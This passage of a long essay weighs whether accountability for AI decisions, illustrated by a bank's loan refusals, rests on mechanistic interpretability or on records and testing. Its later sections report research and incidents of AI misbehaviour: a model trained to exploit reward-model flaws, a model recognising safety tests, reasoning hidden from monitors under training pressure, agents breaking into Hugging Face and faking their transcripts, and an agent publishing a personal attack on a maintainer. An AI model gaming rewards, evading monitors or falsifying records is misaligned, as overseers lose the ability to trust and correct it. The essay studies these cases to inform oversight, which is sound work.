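People who hold the reasons view have a good answer in principle. The experiment can show that low income was not the real ground, but not what is wrong with relying on gender or what would have been a good reason to refuse. Like the documents and testimony in the census case, it is evidence of whether a reason is genuine, and the court must still judge the reason. With this answer, they can still claim that mechanisms don't justify decisions, but they can no longer claim that only engineers have any use for them.

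They can add that comparing similar cases, as the supervisor could with paired letters, lets a reviewer expose a lot of pretext from outside. Slosser and Olsen's focus on the institution helps, because the bank would have to show that it applies its stated rule to everyone. The check works less well for a reason such as "the overall quality of the application", because no two applicants are alike in that respect and there is no clear rule to test.

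Mechanistic methods also can't yet settle such cases on their own. Henselmans and colleagues say that these methods can trace causal links inside smaller models but can't confirm that a verdict rests on morally relevant considerations. Better tools could remove that limitation and let the bank reliably check its refusal letters before sending them, but the bank would still have to defend the long-sentences rule.

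## The case that responsibility rests on records and testing, not on explaining the model

The records view starts from the fact that any defence of the long-sentences rule will come from a person speaking for the bank. Nobody can fine or dismiss a model, so responsibility for a refusal has to fall on the people and organisations that chose, tested, approved and monitored the model. To work out which of them is responsible, an investigator needs contracts, test results, sign-offs and logs, and may never need to know what happened inside the network.

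### Answering to a forum

Much recent work on AI accountability borrows its definition from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about EU institutions. It defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the loan example, the bank is the actor, and the forum might be a supervisor, a court or an ombudsman. An ombudsman who can expose mismanagement but not punish it still counts as a forum, because a parliament can act on the findings.

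Bovens argues that transparency alone is not accountability. If the bank published an attribution graph for every refusal, nobody in particular would have to examine the graphs, and the bank wouldn't have to answer questions about them.

The definition also requires the actor to explain its *conduct*. The bank's conduct includes buying the model, setting the cut-off score, dealing with complaints and deciding to rely on a score that nobody could explain. It doesn't include how the model turned a letter into a score.

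### Proving that the bank followed its own rules

An applicant may doubt that the bank applied the rules it claims to have applied. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) shows how an organisation could prove, without disclosing its model, that it followed its rules. The goal, which the paper calls procedural regularity, is to apply an announced set of rules consistently in every decision.

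One tool is the cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The bank computes a short code from a file and publishes the code. The code reveals nothing about the file, but the bank can't later substitute a different file without being caught.

Suppose the bank commits in this way to its model, an applicant's data and the resulting score. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the model produces that score from those data, without revealing the model or the data. If the applicant sues, a court can order the bank to reveal what it committed to. If the bank claims to have lost the key, the court has reason to infer that the contents would have hurt the bank's case.

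None of this requires anyone to understand the model. But Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity doesn't make a policy good. The bank could prove that it applied the long-sentences rule to everyone, even if the rule were a bad one.

They also suggest proving that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. That proof would be useless for the model that infers gender from the applicant's letter, because the form has no gender entry to reverse. If the bank added one, the model could ignore it and still infer gender from the letter, so the proof would be valid but about the wrong input.

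### Trials instead of mechanisms

A bank can follow its procedure perfectly and still use a model that predicts badly. The philosopher Alex London argues that the remedy is testing, and that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and are still uncertain why it works.

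Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible mechanisms. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, preferring a less accurate model because people can understand it puts patients at risk. Regulators should instead approve a model for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers would test it on varied data and against standard care, and hospitals would keep auditing it.

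This argument is persuasive for diagnosis but less so for lending. A patient and a doctor both want the diagnosis to be right, whereas a loan applicant wants the loan. The evidence for lending is also worse, because a drug trial follows the patients who don't receive the drug, but a bank's records can't show how many refused applicants would have repaid unless the bank lends to some of them as an experiment.

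Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it might do, not on the tool that made it. On this view, a mortgage refusal calls for an explanation whether it came from a clerk or a neural network, while software that sorts holiday photos needs none. The "catch" is that an explanation is useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argues that these people could write those considerations into ordinary software and wouldn't need machine learning.

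The catch seems too strong. A bank can know that income is an acceptable consideration and gender isn't, without knowing how to weigh forty acceptable variables against one another. Robbins's main point is better, but it only partly helps the records view. It puts the duty to explain on the bank, which fits the records view. But if a refused mortgage calls for an explanation, a file of good test results won't provide one.

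Other philosophers disagree about how far the duty extends. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) defends a prima facie duty to make algorithms explicable, one that holds unless something weightier overrides it. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead.

### Logs and approvals for AI agents

The records view has gained support as agents have spread. Agents are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using tools such as email and databases. Suppose the bank's agent collects an applicant's documents, requests a credit report, scores the application and sends the refusal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* predicts that legal compliance for such systems will depend more on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting the model's written reasoning.

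One reason is that the fault may lie outside the model. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that many failures arise from tools, changing external services and human approvals. If the credit agency sent the wrong person's file, the network may have processed it correctly.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls on developers to build agents that log their inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including the plans they rejected. Deployers would protect the logs from tampering. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement applies from December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

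A log is weak evidence if the system under investigation wrote it. *Right to History* (2026) criticises researchers and companies for building rules for agents without tamper-evident records that an outsider could verify. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), agents often record their own approvals. In one example, a mail gateway's log shows that a message was sent, but the firm's authorisation server has no record of a permission covering it. An investigator who read only the agent's log could miss the discrepancy. The paper cautions that its audit verdicts do not establish human intent or legal responsibility.

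In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose a way to settle in advance who must answer for an agent's actions. Their example is a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. She can't approve each one without defeating the purpose of having an agent. She sets its rules beforehand, including when it must stop and consult her, then reviews the logs afterwards and revises the rules. Because she had the opportunity to take precautions, she must answer morally for what the agent does, even if she wasn't at fault. At the bank, the same reasoning would apply to whoever put the agent to work.

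### A model's stated reasons as records

A bank that logs the reasons its model gives also needs to log what shaped them. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, tested this on three fairly small open models. They fine-tuned (further trained) one version of each model on ordinary rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, and another on inverted, self-interested ones. They then posed dilemmas, such as whether to reveal that favouritism had decided an appointment, and two researchers classified the reasons the models gave.

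Without special instructions, the original Llama model cited safety rules or moral principles in 80% of the sampled answers. After fine-tuning on the inverted rules, it cited self-interest in 85%, often describing it as protecting a reputation. But a system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions to a model, could hide this change completely. When the prompt stressed honesty and fairness, the fine-tuned model gave moral reasons in every sampled answer. An opposite prompt made the original model cite self-interest in 85% of answers. Each percentage comes from only 20 answers, and fine-tuning had a weaker effect on one of the other models.

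Nguyen and colleagues conclude that accountability is spread across the people who select the data, fine-tune the model and configure it for use. They want companies to document all three steps and to log the model's reasons as "testimony". The documentation seems more valuable than the log. A bank could make its refusal letters sound principled by adding a few lines to the prompt. A reviewer couldn't detect this from the logged letters alone but could by comparing successive versions of the prompt, which requires no knowledge of the network.

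### When nobody can answer

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) suggests that explaining models would leave much of the accountability problem unsolved. The study analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and identified 20 conditions under which accountability fails. The opacity of AI systems was the most frequently coded theme in the papers, with 54 passages, but it accounted for only 16 passages in the interviews, compared with 38 on unclear or conflicting rules. These counts don't measure how common each problem is, but they suggest that scholars and practitioners worry about different things. The study argues that commercial incentives and differences in power would keep the accountability gap open even if the technical conditions were resolved.

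Several of the conditions also threaten the records view. One is nominal responsibility, where the person named as responsible has no authority to intervene. The loan model's file might contain the signature of a manager who had no power to stop the model from being used. Another is gradual decay, as developers leave and models change until the documentation describes a system that no longer exists.

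The study's test case was OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In February 2026, after a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code proposed by an OpenClaw agent, the agent published a personal attack on him. The person running the agent remained unidentified for over a week. The researchers found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case, though they had chosen an unusually autonomous system. A perfect account of the agent's network would have explained the attack but not identified the operator, whom a register of deployed agents might have identified.

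### What a passed test leaves open

Test records cover only the cases that somebody thought to test, and a model can pass for the wrong reason. London discusses an example in which Rich Caruana and colleagues examined a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The network was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. These patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have endangered them, and tests against past records would not have revealed the danger.

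London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die *given the usual treatment*, and that hospitals should use it only for that. That is right, but someone first had to notice that the prediction didn't fit its proposed use. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model because they could see and correct how it handled asthma. A trial of the proposed use might also have revealed the problem, but it would have put its patients at some risk.

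Test results can sometimes mislead. Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests, so a regulator could have had a complete set of passing results and still known nothing about the cars' emissions on the road. A model can also behave differently in testing and in use without anyone intending it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes systems whose learned goal matches the intended one during training but diverges in use, as when an agent meant to win replies to emails starts sending spam. Test records would also fail to expose the models that worried Seth and Sankarapu, which hide a property during testing.

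Even Kroll and colleagues, whose proposals fit the records view, say that testing a system only from the outside is the least powerful way to verify it. Engineers can verify a system better when they can see its design and test its parts. For ordinary software, that means reading the source code. A machine-learning system's code shows little about the rule it has learned, so the closest substitute for reading source code is mechanistic interpretability.

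The records view has a partial answer. It is mainly a claim about who is responsible, which can be clear even when a failure was never tested for. Kroll and colleagues observe that choosing a system nobody can interpret is itself a design decision. If the bank applied its model to kinds of applicants who were missing from its tests, it chose to do so, and not understanding the model is no excuse.

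But a forum also has to judge whether the testing was good enough, and for that it may need to know how the model could have passed and still been wrong. Examining the model's internals can suggest which cases to test next and can provide evidence that the model passed for the right reason, which matters most where outside tests are easiest to defeat. This is a limited exception to the case for records, because the finding still has to go into the file with a date, a model version and a note of who received it. If an engineer reported the gender feature in March and the bank went on using the model until June, the experiment would identify the fault, but the forum would need the dated report to establish who knew about it.

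## What mechanistic methods show and how far they can be relied on

The loan example has assumed that an engineer can suppress an internal feature for gender and see a refusal become an approval. Real experiments of this kind take longer and are less conclusive. Some of the most fully documented come from Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make an attribution graph, which traces one output back through the model's internal features.

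### Making an attribution graph

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Most layers have an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a block of artificial neurons that processes the information at each token separately. The neurons are hard to interpret because each typically responds to several unrelated things.

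To get around this, Ameisen and colleagues train a second network to imitate the MLPs. Its units are the internal features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, has 30 million of them, but only about 235 are active on an average token. Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

*imitation error + λ × penalty for active features*

The imitation error is the squared difference between the MLPs' outputs and the second network's. The researchers choose λ. A high value leaves few features active, which makes the result easier to read but the imitation less accurate.

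The imitation always has gaps, so the researchers correct it for the one prompt they want to explain. They copy the original model's attention on that prompt and hold it fixed. They add whatever the imitation missed as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

Next they measure the links between features. With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on a later one is a simple product:

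*strength of link = activity of the earlier feature × weight of the connection*

The links into a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can see how much each source contributed.

The graph for even a short prompt can contain millions of links. An algorithm removes the parts with little influence on the output, typically cutting the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. A person then works out what the remaining features mean, largely by reading passages that activate them, and groups related features under one label. The team tried to automate both steps, but found that human labels were more reliable and that no automatic grouping was good enough.

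The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it on that model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested their graph for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

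### How a model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When researchers asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

The attribution graph shows a different method. One path estimates the answer, ending in a feature for "the sum is near 92". A second path works out only the last digit, with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activating one for "the sum ends in 5". The two paths combine to give 95.

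To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6. The model confidently answered 98, keeping the tens digit but changing the last digit to what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the claim that there are two paths, but the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact numbers.

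According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because the model learned to add through one process and to explain addition through another, by imitating explanations in its training text. Its explanation justifies the answer 95, since anyone can check the sum that way, but it falsely describes how the model computed that answer. A bank's language model could make the same kind of false statement in a refusal letter by giving a lawful reason that did not affect the decision.

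The traced mechanism can also resemble the reasons a professional would give. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked the model which one other symptom to check for. It chose visual disturbances. The graph showed that the symptoms had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition not mentioned in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model asked about decreased appetite instead, which fits the main alternative diagnosis.

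A doctor could use that finding, because it shows which diagnosis led to the question. But in another case, the model suggested asking a tired and breathless man about chest pain, and the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was comparing the likely diagnoses at all.

### How often the method works

These examples are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

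Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest imitation of a small 18-layer research model without the corrections for individual prompts. It predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They had left out prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it, so the test was harder than ordinary text. The average error in reproducing the MLPs' outputs was 11.5% for this imitation and 21.7% for the imitation of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

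The corrections make the copy's outputs match the original model's, but its mechanisms may still differ. To compare the mechanisms, the team made the same changes inside the corrected copy and the original. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew in later layers. The graphs still had predictive value. When the team suppressed one feature and measured the effect on another, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly.

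Some of the failures matter for explaining decisions. Asked to choose the year in which the Second World War ended, the model picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature that was active on the correct option, but did not show how the model identified that option as correct. That step took place in the attention, which the method holds fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added attention to the graphs.

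The method also failed to trace where a refusal came from. The researchers disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling, and the model refused to write it, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The imitation network was trained on little text of this kind, and it performs worst on unusual inputs. Unfortunately, unusual applications are also the most likely to end in a dispute.

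A graph also covers only one token. If a bank's model outputs only "refuse", one graph may be enough. If it first writes a page of analysis, the refusal depends on hundreds of earlier tokens, each with its own graph. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can usually get the overall picture of one graph in an hour or two, and that checking it may take longer. An engineer can spend that time on a puzzling case, but a bank couldn't do it for every applicant.

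Outsiders can now use the method on at least some models. Anthropic released tools for tracing circuits in open models, and researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring internal features. This eases the concern that only the developer can reproduce a finding, though it doesn't help an applicant whose bank uses a closed model.

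### Finding a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find an objective that a developer had deliberately hidden in a model. The model had been trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. Its training covered a list of these flaws but rewarded it for exploiting only some, and it went on to exploit the others too.

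Four teams who knew nothing about this training searched the model for worrying behaviour and its causes. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it.

The exercise is better evidence for the value of access than for the value of mechanistic interpretability, because the successful teams used internal features but also searched the training data and tried to provoke the model with unusual prompts. Later work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addresses part of this problem. They gave AI agents the tool that translates internal activity into text and had them investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without the training data. A refused applicant's lawyer would usually be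 in the position of the fourth team.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced circuits in a model with this hidden objective. One flaw it had learned about was that reward models supposedly score recipes higher when they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

In the graph, the features that represented reward models' biases contributed only weakly to the answer. Features active in all sorts of recipes contributed more, apparently because training had also given the model a simple habit of mentioning chocolate. But when the researchers pushed the bias features in the opposite direction, the answer changed to "vegetables".

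Ranking the causes by strength would put the blame on the habit, but asking what could have changed the answer would put it on the hidden objective. A loan refusal could have the same structure if gender lowered the score only slightly but enough to take it below the cut-off. The graph doesn't show which question matters, but for an applicant who suspects discrimination, it is usually what could have changed the decision.

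### What sparse autoencoders are good for

Much of this work uses sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activity at one point in the network as a small number of active features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 working on them and published disappointing results in 2025.

Nanda, the team's leader, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders were very good at suggesting explanations when the researchers didn't know what was happening in a model. When the researchers already knew the concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler tools worked better. One such tool is a linear probe, a basic classifier trained on a model's internal activity to recognise one concept.

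This division implies that, in the loan example, an engineer who already suspects that the model infers gender would probably do better to train a probe for gender than to search millions of features. The search makes more sense when nobody has a specific suspicion to test, as with the long-sentences rule.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports a similar gap in one comparison, where the task was to make a model answer in a chosen language. A simple method that compares average activity between groups of texts scored 84.5 when applied to the model's raw activity and 42.3 when applied to sparse autoencoder features. The two versions worked on different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

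Simple methods that don't require a circuit or a list of features have also had practical uses. Nanda describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to behave perfectly in Anthropic's safety tests because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers measured how its activity differed between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, and the researchers could measure its behaviour again.

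### Anthropic's turn toward text

Over the year to December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion and moved away from full reverse-engineering, partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was working. Lindsey also describes a growing need to understand internal activity, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

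The team now tries to catch misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention, and also investigates incidents afterwards. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation influenced the decision. An applicant or a court would ask similar questions.

The team doesn't yet trust the tools as a main safeguard. They may be good enough for monitoring, where a false alarm takes someone an hour to check, but they would be a poor basis for telling an applicant that her gender decided the outcome.

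A tool's readings can also change when researchers improve it. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, for example, lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. It averages measurements from many tokens, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noisy measurements were corrupting the average. Their revised version discards most of the noise and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. A young science should progress this way, but an expert who relied on the first version for a report in September might have had to correct it in October.

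### From a feature to a cause

Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that researchers often fail to distinguish three claims about a feature: that it represents a concept, that it helps to predict or control what a model does, and that the model uses it in its own computation. Each claim needs its own evidence. Their standards would look roughly like this when applied to the gender feature.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
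|---|---|---|---|
| The feature represents gender | A few letters, picked by the engineer, that activate it | New letters by women activate it and new letters by men don't | It also responds to gender rather than to things that go with gender, such as occupation |
| The feature predicts refusals | A correlation in the data the engineer used to find it | Good predictions on new applications, compared with another method | The predictions hold for other groups of applicants, and the engineer has checked for other explanations |
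| The model used the feature to refuse | The feature is active when the model refuses | Suppressing it produces the approval the engineer predicted | Changing the gender in the letter has the same effect, and the engineer has tested for side effects of the edit and for other routes to the refusal |

By this standard, the experiment in the loan example is moderate evidence. An experiment by Makelov and colleagues, which Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, shows how it could mislead. The edit in that experiment combined two components of a model's activity. One tracked a concept but had no effect on the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally dormant. The edit carried a signal from the first to the second, opening a route that the model had not been using. The answer then changed just as it would have if the model had been using the concept.

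An engineer could make the same mistake with the gender feature and blame gender for a refusal it didn't cause. Conversely, if the model can infer the applicant's gender from the letter in two ways, blocking one may not change the decision, and the bank could wrongly conclude that gender had no effect.

Intervening on a feature is a better way to learn how it affects a model's answers than measuring how closely the two are correlated. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which the open model Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Guo, Li and Chen ranked features by how closely their activity was associated with the model's answers. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it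 to 0.403.

They chose that example afterwards to illustrate the point, but the overall results support it. For four pairings of a model with a sparse autoencoder, they predicted whether removing a feature would make the answer more or less likely. Predictions from a linear probe, which rely on association, were right about the direction in only 17–35% of cases where removal had any effect. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small internal changes, were right in 91–97%.

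Guo and colleagues also prove that, in general, records of a model's activity and outputs can't determine what an intervention would have done. So a bank that logged the internal activity behind every refusal, but deleted the model when it installed a new one, could no longer find out which features had made a difference.

The features that a sparse autoencoder finds depend on how researchers train it. In one experiment in Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey, researchers built artificial data whose true features they knew. A common type of sparse autoencoder recovered 98.4% of those features when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Researchers can't run the same check on a real language model because nobody knows its full set of true features.

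Ameisen and colleagues ran into a related problem with the word "during". They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with that word, and found no single feature that was active on all of them. Larger imitation networks split the concept into even narrower pieces. A "gender feature" might similarly turn out to be dozens of features, each active on only some letters, and the engineer would have to decide which to group together and suppress.

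People also make mistakes when they label features. Even in arithmetic, where the researchers could check a feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they found that they had mislabelled some features by relying on text examples alone. For example, they had labelled a feature for "6 plus 9" as "the sum ends in 5". They expected labels to be much less accurate in vaguer areas, such as the many shades of refusal.

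A result for one prompt may not carry over to others, though some do. For example, the feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in lists of academic references, where the model works out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Swapping it for a "9 plus 9" feature changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. But when Ameisen and colleagues tried to map the connections that hold across all prompts, they found most of the map hard to understand. A supervisor can therefore learn little from a graph of one refusal about how the bank's model treats everyone else.

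Mechanistic methods also give stronger evidence that something is present than that it is absent. Lindsey and colleagues say there is a very significant chance that their method would miss an important safety problem, so failing to find one is only modestly reassuring. The applicant's expert might find a gender feature and build a case on it, but if the bank looked for one and found nothing, that would prove very little.

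### Written reasoning as a rival

A model's written reasoning is much easier to inspect than its internals, and it can be very useful. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post about the official reports, quotes OpenAI's judgement that the monitor it now uses to read such reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

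A model's written reasoning may stop being informative when developers use it to judge the model. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating.

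A supervisor who read only the written reasoning would have seen a great improvement. The bank's model could appear to improve in the same way if engineers trained it to stop mentioning gender in its assessments without checking whether it still used gender.

Written reasoning can also mislead without any such pressure. Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards from an answer it was meant to reach and inventing an intermediate result that would lead there. Someone reading the steps in order would have taken them for a calculation.

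The agents in the July incident tried to alter their transcripts. They believed a scorer would read them, and they researched how to fake, edit or delete them. The evaluator METR investigated the incident and found successful fakery in parts of about 7% of the transcripts it assessed. All of it was small in scale, though METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts.

A model's written reasoning is still often the best lead an investigator has, and an admission in it that the model cheated deserves attention. It is weakest as evidence that the model did nothing wrong, because gender might have influenced an answer even if the reasoning never mentions it. Mechanistic tools are most useful for checking for these unmentioned influences, although they can miss things too.

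### Who can act on a finding

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field's main problem is how it judges success. They want researchers to say who should use a finding and what decision it should help with, and then show that it helps. Developers might use mechanistic findings to change a model's design. A clinician, however, needs to know which facts about the patient support a diagnosis, and a policymaker needs a summary of how the whole system behaves. They would judge a study by how precise its recommended action is and how well that action has been tested.

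Few studies meet this standard. For 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer complained about a lack of actionable content. Orgad and colleagues also point out that many studies explain only a single next token, and that most methods need access to a model's weights, which the companies with the most powerful models usually don't provide.

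Naming the audience for an explanation is good advice and would have prevented some of the confusion about whom mechanistic detail is for. But usefulness is an incomplete test of an explanation. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature can be useful for controlling a model even when researchers are wrong about the mechanism. If suppressing a feature reliably stops a model from scoring women lower, the developer has a good fix, whether or not the feature represents gender. But someone who wants to know why a bank rejected her application needs the explanation to be true.

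### Repairing a model and proving what it did

Today's methods are good enough for debugging because an engineer can test a doubtful explanation. The engineer uses the attribution graph to find a possible cause, changes something, and runs the model on new applications. If the problem remains, the explanation was wrong or incomplete, and the engineer has mainly lost time. A method that gives insight for a quarter of prompts is valuable for this work, provided the engineer can choose which prompts to study and checks that the repair hasn't damaged anything else.

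Someone who has to prove why a model made a past decision about an applicant can't choose an easier prompt to explain. The method works on a quarter of prompts, and the disputed application may not be one of them. Fixing the model later can't confirm the explanation either, because a successful fix shows only that a fault existed, and that fault may not have affected this applicant.

The investigator also needs the version of the model used that day, with the same letter and the same instructions from the bank. If the model picks its words partly at random, the investigator needs those settings too and should run the application many times, because a refusal that occurs in six runs out of ten needs a different explanation from one that always occurs.

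This can be impossible even for well-placed investigators. According to Henry, METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI after the July incident and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry found no mention of interpretability in METR's 91-page report or in OpenAI's report. Someone may have examined the model's internals without reporting it, but the public explanation of one of the year's most serious AI incidents rests mainly on what the agents did and wrote.

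Even with the right model, the experiment has to be stricter. In much of the work on attribution graphs, researchers "suppress" a feature by pushing it to the negative of its normal value or beyond, because they want a clear effect. The applicant wants to know what the model would have decided without information about her gender, and pushing the feature past zero doesn't quite answer that. It would be better to replace the feature's activity with a value that occurs naturally in similar letters where the writer's gender isn't apparent. The engineer should also make changes of the same size to unrelated features. If those also turn the refusal into an approval, the decision was fragile and the gender feature had no special role in it.

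A second team, using a differently trained tool, should then get the same result. The ordinary test of rewriting the letter to suggest another gender, while changing as little else as possible, should also agree. If all these tests agreed, they would make a strong case that gender affected this refusal, because showing that one factor made a difference doesn't require understanding the whole model. Courts have their own rules about expert evidence, and an opposing expert could challenge a single attribution graph with hand-written labels on many grounds.

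Even a successful experiment of this kind may not show whether serious misconduct was deliberate, which is what people most want to know. Nanda imagines a model that puts a major security flaw into the code that is supposed to monitor it. The flawed code would look the same whether the model was sabotaging its overseers or was just confused. Nanda expects no proper response unless somebody can make a rigorous case for what happened and why, and thinks interpretability researchers could realistically do so. They would have to distinguish between two explanations of the same act, which most published circuit analyses have not had to do.

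## What user studies found when people were given explanations

Even a rigorous finding about a model helps a loan officer or an applicant only if they can use it. Researchers can test this by giving some people an explanation, giving others a different one or none, and comparing what the groups do.

Papers on explainable AI seldom report testing their explanations with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers with explainability and interpretability keywords. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a method, and only 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a study with people. The percentage is a little unfair to the field, because some of these papers may make no claim about human readers and the search must have missed some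 studies. But even if the search missed nine out of ten studies, the share would be only 7%.

The studies measure different outcomes. Some test whether people can predict what a model will do, notice when it is wrong, or make better decisions with its help. In others, people affected by a decision say whether they think it was fair and whether they would contest it. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another.

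### Why more trust doesn't mean more understanding

Many studies also ask people how much they trust the model. Suppose the bank starts showing its loan officers explanations, and their average trust in the model rises from 3 to 5 on a seven-point scale. That increase is good if the model is sound but bad if it marks women down, and the survey result would be the same either way. To distinguish these situations, an experiment has to include cases where the model is wrong and check whether people trust it less in them. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

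Even an improvement in decisions can be misleading. Suppose the bank's model gives the right advice on 80 of every 100 applications, and explanations make officers 5 percentage points more likely to follow its advice, whether it is right or wrong. For yes-or-no decisions:

*change in accuracy = share of right advice × extra following of right advice − share of wrong advice × extra following of wrong advice*

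This gives 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5, or 3 percentage points. The officers make three more correct decisions per hundred, but they are no better at telling good advice from bad. The bank could have got the same gain by telling them to defer to the model more often. If the model were right only half the time, the same explanations would not improve accuracy.

Asking people whether they understand the model doesn't solve the problem either, because even people who build models for a living can be confident and mistaken.

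### Data scientists looking for flaws

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input variable, so a user can plot the entire model.

The researchers planted several common problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the model's predictions jump at 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd about this. One person who saw the jump commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and added that it made sense. Only one participant noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. On average,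 participants identified 2.5 of six issues, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

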